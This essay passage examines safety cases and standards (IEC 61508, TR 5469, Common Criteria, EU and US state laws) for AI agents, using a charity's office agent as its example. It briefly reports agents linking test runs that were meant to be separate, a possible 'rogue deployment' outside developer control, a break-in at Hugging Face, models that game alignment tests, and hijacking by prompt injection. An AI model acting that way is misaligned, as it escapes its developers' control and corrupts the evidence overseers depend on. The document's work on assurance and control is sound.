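METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI now helps with the research. The formula also assumes steady growth and a known threshold. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that capabilities could change suddenly with scale, and each agent may need less skill if agents share discoveries, as OpenAI's did.

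Successive reports show the margin shrinking. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that agreement also relied on the models' limited abilities. Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low" in February 2026 but had raised it to "low" by August, as The Next Web reports. In June, a METR progress report (2026) found that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, work that would take a person weeks. METR also considered it plausible that agents inside AI companies had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a model runs outside its developer's control.

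Anthropic's separate argument about AI that automates AI research has followed a similar course. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that the relevant section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind METR's accompanying study of research speed, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a fair reason, but the redactions leave the reader of the safety case relying on METR's judgement.

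Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, its safety case can no longer rest on its inability to cause harm. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that such a model is safe. On this view, if regulators required such a case for each new model, auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under heavy pressure to approve. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not yet make structured, standard claims that others could cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the models to game the tests.

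Westover's objection is most convincing when a claim covers every possible use of a model. Supporting a narrower claim, such as "no program in this test environment can open a connection to the internet", does not require understanding the model. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) likewise builds its argument around the whole system instead of the model alone. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises existing safety cases for frontier AI and recommends drawing more on established assurance practice. But a company that sells a general-purpose model to millions of customers cannot write a narrow claim for each of them, and neither paper solves that problem.

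### Do the engineers' methods fit highly capable AI?

Austin Long, a doctoral student among York's safety assurance researchers, argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026) that it is unclear how to apply safety-engineering methods to advanced AI, or whether they would work, because anyone who tries immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems. He says these are the problems of agent foundations, a branch of theoretical research into what agents and goals are and how an agent relates to the world around it.

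According to Long, engineers normally begin assurance by drawing a boundary between the system, which they can control, and its environment. If the boundary is too narrow, the argument omits some risks, and if it is too wide, the engineers become responsible for risks they cannot affect. They then define the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it will operate, usually considering intended use but not deliberate attack.

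The 2026 incidents show how each of these steps can go wrong. OpenAI's engineers treated each test run as a separate system, but the agents connected the runs. Claude Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation, so it operated outside the conditions its testers had described. An analysis that leaves out attackers helps little when the component under study may itself look for a way around the controls.

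Lu and Bengio partly address the boundary problem by drawing several boundaries. The system under assurance may be a model alone or an agent with its framework. Once engineers have assured that system together with the controls around it, the combination becomes a component at the next level up. This approach can correct a boundary that is too small, provided someone notices the problem. It would not have revealed the message board, which ran between systems that the engineers believed were separate.

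Bloomfield and Rushby take the opposite approach to Long. They consider aligning an opaque model intractable, and guarding it a difficult but more tractable engineering problem. They also wrote in October 2025 that general intelligence was a long way off, and their confidence in engineering is easier to share if that is true. A guard works without a theory of agents if someone can state the harm exactly and the guard would hold even against a skilled model.

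For its worst harms, the office agent meets both conditions. Its engineers can write down who may receive a donor's record, and they can put the gate on a machine the agent cannot change. The conditions are harder to meet for a company that lets its agents write and maintain the systems around them, because the agents' ordinary work may move the boundary the engineers drew.

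## What do standards and laws require?

The charity's trustees can decide for themselves what evidence about their agent to accept, but companies that sell safety equipment, software or powerful AI models also have to consider outside rules. These include the technical standards IEC 61508, for functional safety, and the Common Criteria, for security, as well as ISO/IEC TR 5469, a guidance document on AI. The laws include the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act, and three US state laws on the largest AI developers. None of these prescribes a complete architecture, though IEC 61508 comes closest because it sets a minimum amount of redundancy.

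| Rule | On known flaws | On architecture |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Correct design faults and track failures in use | Minimum redundancy, and independence between functions |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (guidance only) | Test the AI and learn from incidents | Keep AI away from safety functions, or supervise it |
| Common Criteria | Search for flaws and attack the product | Show separation, self-protection and no bypass |
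| Cyber Resilience Act | Sell nothing with known exploitable flaws, and keep patching | Limit the attack surface and the impact of incidents |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Counter attacks that exploit flaws | Redundancy, as one option |
| US state laws | Report serious incidents | Describe the developer's own safeguards |

### Safety integrity levels

Under IEC 61508, engineers estimate how much a protective function has to reduce a risk and then assign it one of four safety integrity levels. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the failure rates that each level allows:

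| Level | Function needed less than once a year: one failure in | Function needed more often, or all the time: one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 100 demands | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 demands | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 demands | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 demands | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

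If a danger arises once a year and the protective function fails one time in 200, an accident will happen about once every 200 years. Some industries exclude level 4 because they consider it unrealistic, but many railway signalling functions meet it.

IEC 61508 doesn't cover harms like a leak of donor records, but the table gives a sense of scale. The trustees' limit for the whole database was one leak in 1,000 years, or 8.76 million hours. If every dangerous failure of the safeguards caused a leak, the safeguards would have to meet level 2. The limit for single records, one leak in 10 years, is slightly too lenient for level 1.

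### How the standard limits hardware designs

Butler and Finelli showed that nobody could establish the strictest rate in the table, one failure in a billion hours, by testing. Engineers calculate such figures from the failure rates of the parts, and IEC 61508 limits what they can conclude from the calculation. Lundteigen and Rausand write in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints* that these limits stop designers from using optimistic failure figures to justify too simple an architecture.

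The usual method depends on three properties:

- **Complexity.** A component is type A if engineers know all its ways of failing, can determine how it behaves when faulty, and have enough failure data. Otherwise it is type B.
- **Safe failure fraction.** This is the share of failures that are either harmless or detected by the equipment itself. If λ_S, λ_DD and λ_DU are the rates of safe, dangerous detected and dangerous undetected failures, the fraction is (λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU).
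- **Hardware fault tolerance.** This is the number of dangerous failures that an arrangement can suffer and still do its job. If any two of three sensors are enough, it is 1.

For type B components, these properties set the highest level that a design can claim:

| Safe failure fraction | Tolerates no failures | Tolerates one | Tolerates two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | Level 1 | Level 2 |
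| 60% to below 90% | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| 99% or more | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 4 |

Suppose a smart sensor has 50 safe failures, 35 dangerous detected ones and 15 dangerous undetected ones in a given period. Its safe failure fraction is 85%, so a level 2 function needs at least two such sensors, no matter how low the calculated failure rate is.

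Lundteigen and Rausand point out that the fraction is only a relative measure. If the sensor had 50 more harmless failures, its fraction would rise to 135/150, or 90%, and one sensor would be enough for level 2. The sensor would still have the same 15 undetected dangerous failures. They question the basis for the table and ask whether such rules give false comfort, but they consider the rules useful for preserving good practice.

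Under this standard, good architecture cannot make up for poor development methods, or vice versa. A function is rated at the lowest level achieved by its hardware, its software or its protection against design mistakes. For example, if the failure calculation supports level 3, the hardware arrangement level 2 and the software methods level 1, the function is rated at level 1.

The standard also requires owners to record failures during operation and recalculate the failure rate. If the rate is too high, they test the equipment more often or replace it. Lundteigen notes that more frequent testing compensates for unreliable equipment without making it more reliable.

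### Independence between parts

The standard's requirement for independence also applies to software that shares a computer. IEC (2010) includes an annex of techniques for keeping software elements on one computer from interfering with one another, but the annex is only guidance. In the mailing-list discussion *Separating critical software modules from non-critical software modules*, Ladkin (2013) confirmed that developers must analyse possible interference, but asked how anyone establishes that the analysis has been done well.

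IEC 61511, a related standard for chemical plants and similar sites, covers separating a plant's ordinary controls from its safety system. The 61508 Association (2023) describes several common arrangements. In an air-gapped design, the two have separate controllers, networks and engineering workstations, often from different suppliers. An interfaced design adds a narrow data link between the controllers. The charity's gate resembles the interfaced design because it runs on its own machine with a narrow connection to the agent.

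### Could a learned classifier meet level 4?

Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, reported results from ExamAI, a German project on auditing AI. They estimated that machine-learning classifiers get between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 cases wrong on common tasks, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. By that estimate, the classifiers fail 10 to 10,000 times too often for level 4, which allows one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. By the rule of three, a classifier would have to pass 30,000 tests without an error to support even the lenient end of level 4.

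More recent results for language models also fall well short of level 4. Gray Swan's best results, 0.3% of attacks in its November contest and 0.8% of runs in its tests of cheating, would both be in the level 2 range. The comparison is rough because these are not classifier error rates and people designed the inputs to cause failures.

The comparison with level 4 is also less direct than it looks because, as Adler and Klaes explain, the numerical targets apply only to random hardware faults. IEC 61508 treats every software fault as a design fault and prescribes development methods rather than a failure rate. A classifier held to the level 4 figure would therefore face a test that conventional software does not. But the standard has no measure of how well its software methods work, so nobody can show that a new set of methods for AI would be equally effective. Adler and Klaes propose assurance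 cases instead, in which developers argue that their chosen measures are sufficient for the particular system.

Lundteigen says the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI. It requires software to have a correct specification, no built-in design faults, a simple structure and predictable behaviour, all of which are hard for a trained model to achieve. Engineers had similar doubts about programmable controllers in the 1980s, when they preferred relays whose wiring they could inspect. IEC 61508 helped make programmable controllers acceptable, but engineers can specify and review a controller's program line by line, which they cannot do with a language model's weights.

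### Guidance on AI in safety systems

ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in 2024 to help engineers use AI in or near safety functions. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I with existing standards and Class II with additional methods. For Class III, they know of no sufficient methods. The document also sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety:

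- Level A: the AI is part of the safety-related system.
- Level B: developers use the AI only to build that system.
- Level C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- Level D: the AI cannot affect the safety function, because of sufficient separation and control. A sandbox is one example.

At level D, engineers can apply existing safety standards whatever the class of AI, and the AI may keep learning while in use. At the other levels, TR 5469 offers no adequate way to use Class III technology, so separation can make an otherwise unusable model acceptable.

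The office agent's language model probably belongs in Class III. Level D seems right if the policy gate is the safety function and runs on a machine the agent cannot change. But the example given for level C is an AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and a hijacked agent would send the gate many more forbidden requests, so an assessor could argue for either level. Level D is more reasonable if the gate gives the same answer however many requests it receives, which the charity would need to test.

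An architecture that can tolerate a failure safely is preferable to improving the AI's quality alone, according to TR 5469. The report suggests a conventional backup, a supervisor that keeps the AI's actions within safe limits, or several AI models that vote. It also warns that simple limits may be so restrictive that the AI adds nothing. The case for voting is the weakest of the three. TR 5469 describes independently trained models as unlikely to make errors on the same inputs, but the coding agents that Ron and colleagues tested often made such shared errors. The report does recommend checking any redundant design for common-cause failures.

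TR 5469 describes an AI system as a model that contains knowledge and a conventional algorithm that queries it, for example to make a prediction. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, criticises this description and compares it with a NASA research aircraft in which a neural network adjusted the commands to the control surfaces. The aircraft's controller itself contained the AI and its output was a command, so an error could directly cause an accident. Ladkin concludes that, in its current form, the guidance does not apply to such systems.

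This is a sound objection to the general description, and it also applies to agents, whose models choose actions. It is less damaging to the recommended designs, because they include a supervisor that limits an AI controller's output. Ladkin also says the document does not define "model", but the published version defines "AI model".

TR 5469 contains no requirements, though Ladkin notes that courts may still treat such documents as evidence of professional practice. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* says the first part of TS 22440 will set requirements, including some on architectures. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples and was still a committee draft in April 2026.

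### The Common Criteria

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) are an international standard that independent laboratories use to evaluate the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. The standard has separate requirements for finding flaws and for architecture.

Vulnerability analysis has five grades. In the lowest, the evaluator searches public sources for known flaws and tries simple attacks. In the highest, the evaluator analyses the design methodically and attacks it with the skill, time and equipment of a very capable adversary.

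For architecture, the developer has to explain how the product keeps its security domains separate, starts up securely, protects itself from tampering and prevents anyone from bypassing its security functions. The last two properties closely match Anderson's first two requirements for a reference monitor. The developer chooses the design but has to show that it has all these properties.

The standard's lowest assurance package requires only the simplest search for flaws and no description of the security architecture. Every higher package requires both a flaw search and an architecture description. The description serves as evidence for the developer's argument, and the evaluator also uses it to look for weaknesses.

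### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to hardware and software that companies sell in the EU. An annex lists the essential requirements, and the first specific one is that products reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Manufacturers must also list the components in their software, test it regularly, fix flaws without delay and distribute security updates. The duty to test matters because manufacturers could otherwise meet the first requirement more easily by not looking for flaws.

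The same annex requires products to limit their attack surface, reduce the impact of incidents, process only the data they need, and minimise harm to other devices and networks. These are architectural goals, but the Act does not specify how to meet them. The requirements apply "where applicable" and according to the manufacturer's own risk assessment.

If a company sold the office agent as a product, the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities could be hard to meet, because prompt injection is a known weakness that nobody can fully patch. But the Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively under practical conditions. A seller could argue that hijacking the model achieves little when a gate and narrow permissions limit its access to the data. The seller would then be using architecture to meet a requirement about known flaws, though regulators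 may not accept this. The charity would be outside the Act if it built the agent only for its own use.

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours of learning about them. Ruohonen and Timmers (2024), in *Vulnerability Coordination*, compare this category with the US category of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA's catalogue lists a flaw only when there is a clear remedy, but the EU duty can begin before anyone has a fix.

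### The AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which developers "may" achieve through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The systems must also resist attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers need measures against poisoned training data, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality. These measures can include separation, but the article does not require it.

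The charity's agent would probably not count as high-risk. That category covers AI used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and AI in certain regulated products.

According to National Law Review, an EU amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives Europe's standards committee time to publish detailed standards, which may be more specific about architecture than the law.

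### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on large developers of the most capable models. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, choose safeguards and protect unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. A developer could address this risk with sandboxes, monitoring or training, since the law prescribes none of them.

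Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face would not have met that condition. It might have qualified under a separate category for models that deceive their developer to subvert controls, but only if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028. Neither law requires a particular architecture. An auditor can check that a company follows its published framework, but if the framework barely covers isolation, compliance with it will show little about isolation.

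### Why do the rules favour lists?

Regulators find a list of known flaws easier to check than an architecture. Two inspectors who compare a product's software components with the CVE list would probably reach the same result, but they might well disagree about whether an architecture drawing shows every path. Ladkin's question about interference analysis applies here too, because the existence of an analysis does not show that it is good. Adler and Klaes describe the same problem with safety standards generally. An auditor can check every document a standard requires, but the argument that those documents together establish safety remains implicit.

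Laws also cover a wide range of products. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to both baby monitors and industrial software, and its drafters wanted "objective-oriented and technology-neutral" requirements. A detailed architecture that suited one would make little sense for the other, and might be out of date before the law took effect. A rule against selling products with known exploitable flaws can apply to both.

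IEC 61508 shows that regulators can turn architecture into a checklist. Anyone can check whether a design has two sensors, for example. But one of the standard's measures, the safe failure fraction, can improve while the number of undetected dangerous failures stays the same. A better checklist would test the boundary itself. An inspector could run the charity's program of forbidden requests, which would take less expert judgement than reviewing the whole design. The committee working on the AI Act's standards could include such tests before the high-risk obligations begin.
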